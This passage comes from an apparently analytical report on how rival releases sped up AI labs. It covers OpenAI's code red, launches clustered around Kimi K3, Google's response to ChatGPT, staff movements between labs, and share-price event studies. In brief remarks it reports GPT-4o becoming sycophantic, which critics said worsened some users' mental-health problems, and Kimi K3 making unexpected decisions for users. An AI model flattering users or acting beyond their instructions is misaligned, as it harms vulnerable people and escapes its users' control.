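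The resources ChatGPT gained are harder to measure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" and redirected internal resources. Kahn writes that the purpose was to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT, and Simo confirmed an increase in resources. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* also reports daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. None of these reports gives the number of chips reallocated or how many of the company's roughly 3,200 employees moved.

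OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a Fortune (2025) conference that a big part of the aim was to push "the rate at which we see improvement in focus areas within the models". If it worked, that would be capability acceleration. If the code red gave those areas 20% more computing power for eight weeks, and the pace of progress rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, those weeks would produce about 61 days' worth of progress instead of 56. The 20% figure is made up, but even doubling the computing power would gain only 23 days on the same assumption.

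Other work presumably slowed down. The memo's stated targets were ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, which matter to users but are only a small part of frontier capability. Schechner and colleagues saw Altman as prioritising popularity over research and suggesting that the company might have to pause its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can outthink people at almost all tasks). If they are right, Gemini 3 may have slowed the research that most concerns people worried about a race.

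Some of this shift might have happened anyway. OpenAI had already declared a "code orange", a lower level of urgency than code red, over the quality of ChatGPT, after users complained that GPT-5 was cold and unhelpful. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, confirmed earlier code reds in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), and Kahn and colleagues name DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude among the threats that prompted them.

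Altman later said he expected one or two code reds a year, each lasting six to eight weeks, according to Particle News. OpenAI would then spend between 12 and 31 percent of the year in a code red, so some of its launches would fall inside one by chance. He also said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared. The memo was thus a response to an expected loss, and OpenAI delayed projects because of it whether or not the loss came.

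### Two launches within minutes

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre's *MondAI Roundup* (2026). OODA Loop described OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's.

If either company was reacting, it had learned of the other's plans beforehand and moved only the announcement. It could have moved the announcement earlier or later. A lab with a finished model might hold it back a few days to launch alongside a competitor, which would make the effect on its launch date, T₀ − T₁, negative.

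The Super Bowl partly explains the coincidence. Both companies had advertisements in it that Sunday, and OpenAI's was for Codex, its coding product, so each had a good reason to launch that week regardless of the other. The Super Bowl does not explain why they launched in the same minute, but OpenAI stood to gain from that timing. As Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) points out, Anthropic was comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 just as OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 for coding, so the comparison was out of date almost as soon as Anthropic published it.

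### The launches after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and share prices fell around the launch. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days later (Google Cloud, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*), and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 three days after that (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, counts both releases among the competitive responses to Kimi K3 (2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

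Work on both models began well before July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) says that Google built the model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it had released in May. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026. Kimi K3 could have affected when these models came out, and perhaps their prices, but hardly what they could do.

It is unclear whether Kimi K3 affected the dates. The Verge found an earlier plan for GPT-5.2's launch, but no reporter has found one for either of these launches. Google also released two other models and a security agent on the same day, which would be a lot to organise in five days. Anthropic was still ahead of Moonshot when Kimi K3 came out. According to Taboga, Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index at release, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. American labs were launching about once a fortnight in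 the first half of 2026, and at that rate roughly one in nine eight-day periods would contain two or more launches by chance.

### Do labs keep models in reserve?

Sequences like these have led some commentators to suspect that US labs hold back trained models to release when a competitor gets ahead. Taboga considers the July launches consistent with this but says no public evidence confirms it.

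Labs do hold finished models for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Anthropic with Mythos, but nobody has shown that they do this to answer a rival. A lab may be waiting for safety tests, for chips to run the model on or for a marketing date. A lab that always has several models in progress will also usually have one nearly ready when a competitor launches, and Simo told Axios that OpenAI works on several versions at a time.

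In 2026 Google appears to have released models as they became ready rather than holding them back to answer rivals. In May it said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in internal testing and would launch the following month, according to Android Central's *Google thinks Gemini 3.5 Flash can finally make AI agents more useful*. A lab saving a model for a rival's launch has little reason to announce when it will come out. The three models Google launched after Kimi K3 all came from its Flash line, which it sells on speed and cost. That would be an odd choice if Google had been holding a stronger model to answer Kimi K3.

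The conjecture is testable in principle. If labs hold finished models in reserve, the wait between finishing a model and launching it should be shorter when a rival has just launched. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know when the models were finished.

A reserve would also limit how much rivals can speed each other up. A lab cannot launch a model before finishing it, so if it finishes on date F, the launch acceleration T₀ − T₁ cannot exceed T₀ − F, the wait it had planned. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 60 days and normally waits 50 days before launching, but competition permanently cuts the wait to 30 days. Every later launch comes 20 days earlier than it would have, but the launches are still 60 days apart. Eliminating the remaining wait would bring them forward by only another 30 days. To launch even earlier, the lab would have to finish models faster, which is capability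 acceleration.

### Launching early or waiting

A lab with a finished model has to weigh the customers it may lose by waiting against what it could do with the extra time. Kahn and colleagues quote Altman as saying, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen". A former OpenAI researcher told them that Google overtaking OpenAI in raw performance would essentially end OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers.

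There is some data on the payoff from launching early, though from much smaller projects. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 adaptations of popular base models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. They examined how an adaptation's likes varied with how long after the base model it appeared and how many other adaptations of the same base came out that week. They controlled for downloads of both the adaptation and its base model.

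Releasing an adaptation 30 days later is associated with an estimated 3 percent fewer likes. Doubling the number of competitors in the release week is associated with about 4.5 percent fewer, roughly the same drop as a six-week delay. A developer who cared only about likes would therefore often do better to let a busy week pass than to launch minutes after a rival.

These results may not carry over to frontier labs. They measure likes rather than revenue, and the developers who released late may have differed in other ways from those who released early. A frontier lab also has paying customers who can leave while it waits. But crowding gives labs a reason to avoid each other's launches, which works against the clustering that fear of losing customers would produce.

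Limited computing capacity can also be a reason to wait. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. A lab that rushes out a popular model without enough chips to run it has to turn away some of the customers it hoped to win.

### Does an earlier launch mean less testing?

If OpenAI moved GPT-5.2 up by as much as 20 days, it may have lost up to 20 days of testing, or none if the planned wait was for marketing. Employees reportedly wanted a later date, which is the best evidence that the extra time would have been useful, but they wanted it to improve the model, and Bellan does not mention safety tests. Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessors on pretty much every dimension, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Her answer does not settle whether OpenAI cut testing short, because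 a model can be safer than its predecessors and still get less testing than planned.

Even during its code red, OpenAI let a safety problem delay a product. On the day it launched GPT-5.2, it postponed its "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 while it worked on distinguishing teenagers from adults.

The code red may have affected safety more through training than through testing. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Schechner and colleagues report that an earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic that critics said it worsened some users' severe mental-health problems. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst of this. If he was wrong, competition would have caused the problem by changing what OpenAI trained for, though longer testing before launch might have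 caught it.

The evidence from 2026 is no more direct. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. But every lab launches models with known flaws, and nothing connects Moonshot's decision to launch despite this one to a rival's schedule.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. Hill and Stein (2025), whose approach Liu and colleagues borrow, studied biologists racing to determine the structures of proteins. The most promising projects drew the most competition, and researchers finished them faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein could establish this because biology has objective measures of how good a structure is. Repeating the study on AI labs would require the planned and actual length of each model's testing.

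### Whether an early launch speeds up the next model

AI models now help build other AI models, so getting one sooner might speed up development of the next. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

But they did all this before the release. A lab's researchers can use a model as soon as it works, so launching it to the public 20 days sooner doesn't give them earlier access. This kind of feedback makes capability acceleration more worrying, because a lab that finishes a model sooner can start using it sooner, but it gives little reason to worry about launch dates.

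Customer feedback does depend on the launch. According to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026), Google said it had built Gemini 3.6 Flash on feedback from customers and developers. The model came out 63 days after Gemini 3.5 Flash. If Google had launched 3.5 Flash ten days earlier, it could have had that feedback up to ten days earlier, and perhaps released 3.6 Flash earlier too. The second release would have moved up by at most ten days, and by less if anything else was holding up the work.

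## Google after ChatGPT: staff moved to answer a rival

Reassigning staff lets a lab start responding to a rival before it can train a new model. Google reportedly did this after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By mid-December, The New York Times had reported a "code red" at Google, a term OpenAI would use three years later. According to ITPro's summary of the report, *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products until the company's conference in May. Google also told staff to build image generators to compete with OpenAI's DALL-E.

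Pichai later denied declaring a code red but said he had asked teams to move with urgency, as Kahn (2023) recounts in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*. The New York Times had internal memos and a recording of a meeting, so the reassignments are better supported than the "code red" label. The Times did not report how many people Google reassigned.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out and just before Microsoft launched one in its Bing search engine. Only selected testers could use Bard until the public got access in March. Google would not tell Kahn how many people had worked on it. Later that year The Information reported that the team had grown to several hundred. Legal reviews of new features could take a single day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter took a week.

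### What Google already had

Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, said that Bard would run on a small version of an existing model, LaMDA, a conversational model Google had unveiled two years earlier. Kahn reports that Google had held LaMDA back because its answers could be wrong, biased or disturbing. A chatbot also seemed to offer less room for advertising than a page of search results.

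Most of Google's work in response to ChatGPT went into turning LaMDA into a product. Google used contract workers to rate Bard's answers, and one told the Washington Post that they got as little as five minutes to assess detailed answers on complex subjects. A count of Google's researchers would leave out this extra labour.

ChatGPT also lowered the standard a chatbot had to meet before Google would release it. Pichai said in 2025 that Google's chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out, but that he was excited because "the window had shifted", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Once millions of people were happily using a chatbot that made mistakes, Google risked less by releasing another. A rival's release can therefore bring a launch forward by lowering this standard, even if the model is no better than it would have been.

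Pichai also said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If that means three to six months after ChatGPT, Google would have launched between the end of February and the end of May 2023. Bard opened to the public on 21 March, so on that reading ChatGPT brought the launch forward by at most about ten weeks, and possibly not at all. However, Pichai was speaking almost three years later and had an obvious reason to say that Google had been close behind.

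### Merging Brain and DeepMind

Google had two leading AI research groups in 2022: Google Brain, based in California, and DeepMind, a London-based company it bought in 2014. On 20 April 2023, 141 days after ChatGPT's release, Google combined them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Pichai told staff that this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). Alba and Love described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind (*Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, 2023). The combined group released its first flagship model, Gemini, on 6 December 2023.

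The merger added no researchers. Jeff Dean, who became Google's chief scientist that day, told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to fragment the company's resources. Brain, other parts of Google Research and DeepMind were each developing large models, which split the computing power and the best people. Dean proposed a single model, which became Gemini.

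A lab can put more people on a project by reassigning its own staff, hiring from a rival or bringing in people new to the field. Only newcomers directly increase the total number of researchers. Suppose labs A and B each have 400 people building frontier models and 200 doing other research. Suppose a lab's pace is the square root of the number of people building its models, the same diminishing return Gan assumes for computing power. Lab A then adds 41 people.

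| Where Lab A gets 41 people | Lab A's pace | Lab B's pace | Researchers at both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Its own other research | 21 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Lab B's model team | 21 | 18.9 | 1,200 |
| Outside the field | 21 | 20 | 1,241 |

Lab A speeds up by 5 percent in every case. If it reassigns its own staff, its other research loses a fifth of its people. If it hires from Lab B, Lab B slows down by slightly more than Lab A speeds up. If it hires newcomers, neither lab loses anything in this calculation, but in practice newcomers need training, so they contribute later.

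Hiring from a rival can still speed up the field if the new staff bring knowledge with them. If the 41 people from Lab B knew a method that made Lab A's team 10 percent more productive, Lab A's pace would be 23.1, and the two labs' combined pace would rise from 40 to 42 without any additional researchers. Economists call this effect learning by hiring, and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also treats the movement of key people between frontier labs as a transfer of knowledge, and describes Google Brain as OpenAI's main source of talent.

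Concentrating staff could have a much larger effect. If one company has two teams of 400 building separate models, each works at a pace of 20. A single team of 800 would work at 28.3, so it would finish a smaller team's 12-month project in about eight and a half months. The company would have one model instead of two, and the calculation ignores the time needed to coordinate people in London and California. But it shows how the merger could have sped Google up considerably without new hires.

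### Whether Google would have got there anyway

The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT sped Google up. Google had kept LaMDA from the public since 2021, but announced a chatbot based on it within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. It had owned DeepMind for nine years without merging it with Brain, but did so within five months of the release. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, dates the project to early 2023 in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Pichai has listed Gemini and the merger among what Google did after ChatGPT. A year after the merger, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, he credited combining research teams with helping to accelerate the Gemini models. If he was right about that, and Google combined the teams because of ChatGPT, this was capability acceleration, which the reports on GPT-5.2 do not show.

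But Google had most of what it needed before ChatGPT came out. Its researchers had invented the transformer in 2017, the design behind modern language models. Dean and Vinyals were already leading work on general-purpose models at Brain and DeepMind. Dean's argument against splitting computing power did not depend on ChatGPT and would have become more pressing as training runs grew. Google might have merged the groups in 2023 to save computing power even if OpenAI had released nothing.

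Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would still have released something. It already had GPT-4 in-house when it launched ChatGPT, and released the newer model 104 days later, on 14 March 2023. If GPT-4 would have alarmed Google just as much, ChatGPT brought Google's response forward by at most about 104 days. This upper limit applies only to the effect of ChatGPT, not to the effect of competition from OpenAI in general.

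The date of Dean's memo would help to settle how much ChatGPT had to do with the merger. If he wrote it before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, Google was already moving towards a single model. If he wrote it in the weeks afterwards, ChatGPT looks much more important. Dean has said Google should probably release the memo. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis told staff that the leaders had been coordinating their work "over recent months", which fits either account.

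ChatGPT very likely led Google to release Bard earlier, by at least some weeks. It is less certain that ChatGPT also sped up Gemini, because that depends on why Google merged the groups and how much time the merger saved. Gemini came out 371 days after ChatGPT, which is enough time to train a new model with a real gain in capability, but also enough for Google to have built Gemini on its own schedule.

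### Counting researchers

Better staffing data could show whether Google put more people on frontier models, and where those people came from. The five main sources of this data all have large gaps.

| Source | Lag | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcements | Days after the decision, which may have taken months | Large reorganisations | Presents plans as results and seldom gives headcounts |
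| Job postings | Often weeks or months before the new employee starts | Advertised vacancies, but not reassignments or private offers | Counts jobs that nobody fills |
| Professional profiles | Months, and sometimes years for research datasets | People who keep a public profile | Relies on vague or outdated job titles |
| Author lists | Months after the work | People credited on published work | Counts brief and full-time contributors alike |
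| Reported moves between labs | Days or weeks | Mostly well-known researchers | Misses most moves and may count some twice |

Professional profiles offer by far the most data. Li and colleagues used a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries, identified AI jobs from 213 keywords and tracked workers' moves between companies. In 2022, the top tenth of companies hired 73 percent of the AI workers who changed employer, up from 56 percent in 2010.

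But this dataset is poorly suited to studying Google's response to ChatGPT. It ends in 2022 because coverage of job changes deteriorates after that, and it dates moves only by year. It treats all companies with the same parent as one, so it misses reassigned staff, such as a researcher moving from Brain to DeepMind. It includes only publicly listed companies, so it misses hires from rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It classifies each move by the job the person left, so a move into AI from another occupation does not count as an AI move.

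Other profile data extend slightly later but are no more precise about timing. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) identified about 1.2 million AI workers in American records from 2010 to 2023. It links two companies if one has hired an AI worker from the other in the past five years. That window may be reasonable for studying how knowledge spreads, but it is too long to detect a response that takes five months.

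Contracts can delay moves too. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. Someone who decided to leave in response to a release in January might not join a rival until the following January, when some of what they knew would be out of date.

The most useful recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported them in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki compiled the data from public information in August 2026 and excluded managers, interns and non-technical staff. It may have undercounted the researchers and engineers.

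| Company | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all grew, so they must have hired many of their new staff from other companies, universities or outside the field, not just from one another. Zeki's figures do not separate these groups, so they do not show how much the total number of AI researchers rose.

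Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023. DeepMind and Google Brain merged that quarter, so the ratio would be too high if Zeki counted any former Brain staff as new hires. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 percent of the people who left Google DeepMind and 15.6 percent of those who joined. Zeki also reports this as a net loss of expertise, but the number of these specialists at the lab could still have grown. At two hires per departure, the lab would hire 31 of them for every 19 it lost.

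Author lists can help track where a team's members went. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the authors within a year, some of them to Gemini. Author lists may become less timely because DeepMind has introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers.

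The departures may partly be a delayed effect of Google's response to ChatGPT. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined DeepMind before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In August 2026 Dean and Vinyals left to start a company, and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab. Staff also cited rivals' pay offers and low morale, so the merger is only one possible reason. But if concentrating on Gemini drove researchers away, Google gained some of its speed in 2023 by giving up progress in later years.

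Counts based on news coverage are much smaller and less reliable. Keenable, whose software compiles these counts from the web, produced four totals for moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* found 41, *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* found 48, *Frontier AI talent movement* found 25 and *Meta drew the largest share of reported frontier-lab researcher moves since 2025* found 19. The totals differ partly because some counts define a frontier lab more broadly than others. Meta was the top destination in the counts of 41 and 19, while OpenAI ranked first in the count of 25.

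### Meta's hiring in 2025

In the space of a few months, Meta responded both to a rival's release and to its own disappointing model. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to match leading American models at much lower cost. Within about a week, press reports described four "war rooms" of Meta engineers studying how DeepSeek had done it and what Meta could use in Llama, its own series of models. Meta had moved existing staff to a new task, as Google did in its code red.

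Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, and many developers found it weaker than they had expected. In June, Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. Meta then recruited heavily from rivals. Of the 41 moves Keenable counted, 24 were to Meta, most of them in June and July. Thirteen researchers joined in June, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office.

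The timing suggests that Llama 4 mattered more than R1. If R1 had been reason enough, Meta could have started recruiting on this scale in February. Instead it started about two months after Llama 4, a plausible amount of time to plan a new lab and negotiate with researchers. If Llama 4 had succeeded, Meta would have had much less reason to replace its AI leadership, whatever DeepSeek had released.

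But Llama 4 was disappointing only by comparison with other models. R1 and releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all helped to raise the standard. Without R1, Llama 4 would still have trailed the best American models, so Meta would probably have reorganised anyway. Llama 4 might have looked like a success if none of Meta's rivals had improved. Meta's disappointment was the immediate cause of the hiring, and competition contributed to that disappointment, but no single release was clearly responsible.

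It is also unclear whether the hiring sped up AI development as a whole. Goldman reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Their departure presumably slowed OpenAI somewhat, while Meta gained the labour and knowledge of those who joined it. Fortune (2026) singled out Meta among the companies giving AI researchers large cash packages. Higher pay attracts people to the field, so Meta's offers may eventually increase the total number of researchers, though many of the newcomers would need years of training first.

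## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: what share prices show about rivals

Share prices are public and react faster than headcounts. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value. On 17 July 2026, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3 in Beijing, the competing Chinese lab Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) lost 28 percent. These falls roughly indicate how much investors expected each release to cost other companies, but they don't show whether those companies then developed AI any faster.

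### How an event study works

An event study compares asset prices around a dated event with the prices expected had the event not occurred. Lawyers often use event studies in securities cases, and *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) sets out the steps. The analyst takes a stretch of trading days and estimates how the share's daily return usually moves with the market's. This gives two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is the share's typical return on a day when the market stays flat, and is usually close to zero. The second, b, is called beta and measures the share's sensitivity to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.5 typically moves 1.5 percent when the market moves 1 percent.

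The analyst then uses the market's return on the day of the event to predict the share's return, and subtracts the prediction from what happened:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm).

Here R is the share's actual return, Rm is the market's return, and AR is the abnormal return, the part of R that the market's movement does not explain. The sum of AR over the event window is the cumulative abnormal return. The predicted return stands in for what the share would have returned without the event, so any error in the prediction carries over into the result.

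Taboga gives returns from the close on Friday 24 January 2025 to the close on Monday 27 January, which is one trading day. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5 percent. The betas in this table are illustrative, and a is zero throughout.

| Company | Actual return | Illustrative beta | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | 2.0 | −3.0% | −14.0% |
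| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | 1.1 | −1.65% | −2.55% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | 1.0 | −1.5% | −0.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | 1.2 | −1.8% | +2.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | 1.2 | −1.8% | +3.7% |

For the smaller share price movements, the estimated abnormal return depends heavily on which index represents the market. The Nasdaq 100, which contains more technology companies, fell 3.0 percent. If Alphabet has a beta of 1 against that index, its abnormal return shrinks to −1.2 percent.

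Share prices also fluctuate for reasons nobody can identify, so the analyst has to compare the abnormal return with its usual daily variation. If Alphabet's abnormal return normally has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a fall of 2.55 points is 1.7 standard deviations, a little short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Nvidia's fall would exceed that threshold under any plausible assumption about its usual variation. Longer windows contain more noise. Over six days, Alphabet's standard deviation would be about 3.7 points, and a release would have to move its share price by more than 7 percent to reach the threshold.

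### Similar falls in the indices, different losers

Taboga compares the R1 window with a Kimi K3 window that runs from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
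| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

These are raw returns, from which Taboga has not subtracted a predicted return. He presents them as a description rather than an estimate of what the releases caused.

He argues that different companies' shares fell after each release because investors learned different things from the two models. R1 appeared cheap to build and run. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, and estimates put the cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. If strong models could be this cheap, labs might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's cost figures, but investors did not have those analyses on 27 January.

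Kimi K3 offered a smaller saving than R1 had. Moonshot charged $15 for a million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29 percent less. In Taboga's view, investors had learned that there was one more credible supplier at the existing price. That is worst for companies that sell little besides models, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares hardly moved. According to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*, Goldman Sachs likewise attributed the falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares to worries about volatile prices and about how long any Chinese lab could keep its lead.

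Part of the contrast arises because Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed when R1 came out. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and MiniMax listed at about the same time, so nobody can say how much they would have lost after R1. Among the companies in both columns, the pattern is weaker but still there. Nvidia lost much less after K3 than after R1, while Alphabet and Meta, which have their own AI labs, did worse after K3 than after R1. Meta had gained after R1, and investors may have thought that a company spending heavily on AI for its own products would benefit from cheaper models.

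### Choosing the window

Taboga warns that the limits of both windows are somewhat arbitrary. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices mostly moved a week later, after people had tried the model and analysts had written about it. A window covering only the release day and the day after would have missed the fall.

Waiting for prices to move before choosing the window causes the opposite error. There were six trading days from 21 to 28 January. If a share moves unusually far on 5 percent of days, the chance of at least one such day in six is 26 percent, even without important news. This matters little for Nvidia because its fall was so large, but it makes Alphabet's fall much weaker evidence of a reaction.

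For Kimi K3, Taboga's window opens too early for Hong Kong. The journalist 张 (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* ("Zhipu plunges, Kimi is only the trigger"), dates the release to the early hours of 17 July, Beijing time, after trading on the 16th had ended. Zhipu lost 28.49 percent and MiniMax 15.62 percent on the 17th, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). If these figures and Taboga's are both correct, Zhipu had already lost about 9 percent on the 16th and MiniMax about 2 percent. Zhipu fell another 19.56 percent on Monday 20 July, after Taboga's window had closed.

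| Trading days included | Change in Zhipu's share price |
|---|---|
| 17 July | −28.5% |
| 16 and 17 July (Taboga's window) | −35.1% |
| 17 and 20 July | −42.5% |
| 16, 17 and 20 July | −47.8% |

Zhipu's shares had been falling for other reasons too. On 8 July its first large investors became free to sell, which would roughly triple the number of shares available to trade, according to FT中文网's *From scarcity to execution*. The next day Zhipu announced that it would issue up to 19.8 million new shares. TechWeb's closing price and Taboga's percentage imply that the shares closed at about HK$1,706 on 15 July, already 43 percent below a peak of HK$2,980. By that estimate, the day of K3's release accounts for only about a quarter of the fall from the peak to HK$1,107.

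Still, HK$1,107 is suggestive because it is within 1% of HK$1,097, where Zhipu's shares closed on 12 June, the day before the company released GLM-5.2. That model briefly made Zhipu the leading Chinese lab for coding, and the shares returned to about their earlier price after K3 overtook it.

Moonshot was also preparing to list in Hong Kong, as 张 points out, which would give investors another Chinese AI lab to buy shares in. Zhipu's shares may have fallen partly because Moonshot would soon compete with it for investors, not only for customers. K3 made Moonshot's listing more attractive, so any such fall is an effect of the release, but it has little to do with whether Zhipu's model could keep up.

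When Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu again fell sharply, according to IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026). The July share sales cannot explain this second fall, which makes it more likely that the K3 release caused much of the first one.

The American figures are harder to interpret. A sell-off in chip shares had begun before K3 came out, and Fortune (2026) reported that the chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent on 17 July despite a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. Companies were also reporting earnings, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga points out that K3's effect could have been larger than the observed falls, because other news may have pushed prices up.

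### Studies with larger samples

Averaging over many companies removes some of this noise. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, studied 3,474 American companies after R1's release, excluding AI developers and their hardware suppliers. Zhao classified 733 of them as highly exposed to generative AI because they had mentioned it on earnings calls in 2023 or 2024. From 21 to 28 January 2025, these companies' abnormal returns were about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others', equivalent to roughly $200 billion in market value. Zhao predicted normal returns from the market's returns, company size, and share price relative to company assets.

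Zhao ran two placebo tests. One repeated the calculation over the six trading days before the release, and the other replaced mentions of generative AI with mentions of tariffs, which were also in the news. Neither showed a significant difference. The gains lasted at least a month, so they were probably not just a brief burst of enthusiasm.

The developers and suppliers that Zhao had left out lost an average of 4.6 percent. We can learn little from this average about the labs that compete with DeepSeek, because the group combines seven large technology companies with the entire American computer and electronics industries, and most of its members sell hardware. On the single day that Taboga measures, Meta and Amazon gained while Nvidia fell steeply.

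ChatGPT's release produced a similar contrast between its users and its competitors. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang (2025) found that shares of companies whose employees did work that generative AI could affect gained almost 5 percent relative to those of other companies in the following two weeks. But *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) found no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI did not move its shares significantly either. Microsoft and Apple shares did gain when the companies built OpenAI's technology into their products, and Terada concludes that OpenAI complements these companies more than it competes with them.

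Google's behaviour is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google had reassigned teams to compete with OpenAI, yet its parent company's shares showed no significant reaction. Investors may have taken longer than Google's managers to see the threat. The test could also have missed a large effect. If a share's abnormal return normally varies by 2 percentage points a day, a one-day study can't reliably detect anything smaller than about 4 percent, or $40 billion for a company worth $1 trillion.

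Studying many releases at once helps with this problem but creates another. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measured exposure by how closely a company's shares had followed growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. Across 29 frontier releases, the most exposed fifth of companies returned 1.7 percentage points more than the least exposed fifth between the release and five trading days later. Adjusting for recent price trends and company characteristics such as size and profitability reduced the difference to 0.9 points, which was significant only at the 10 percent level.

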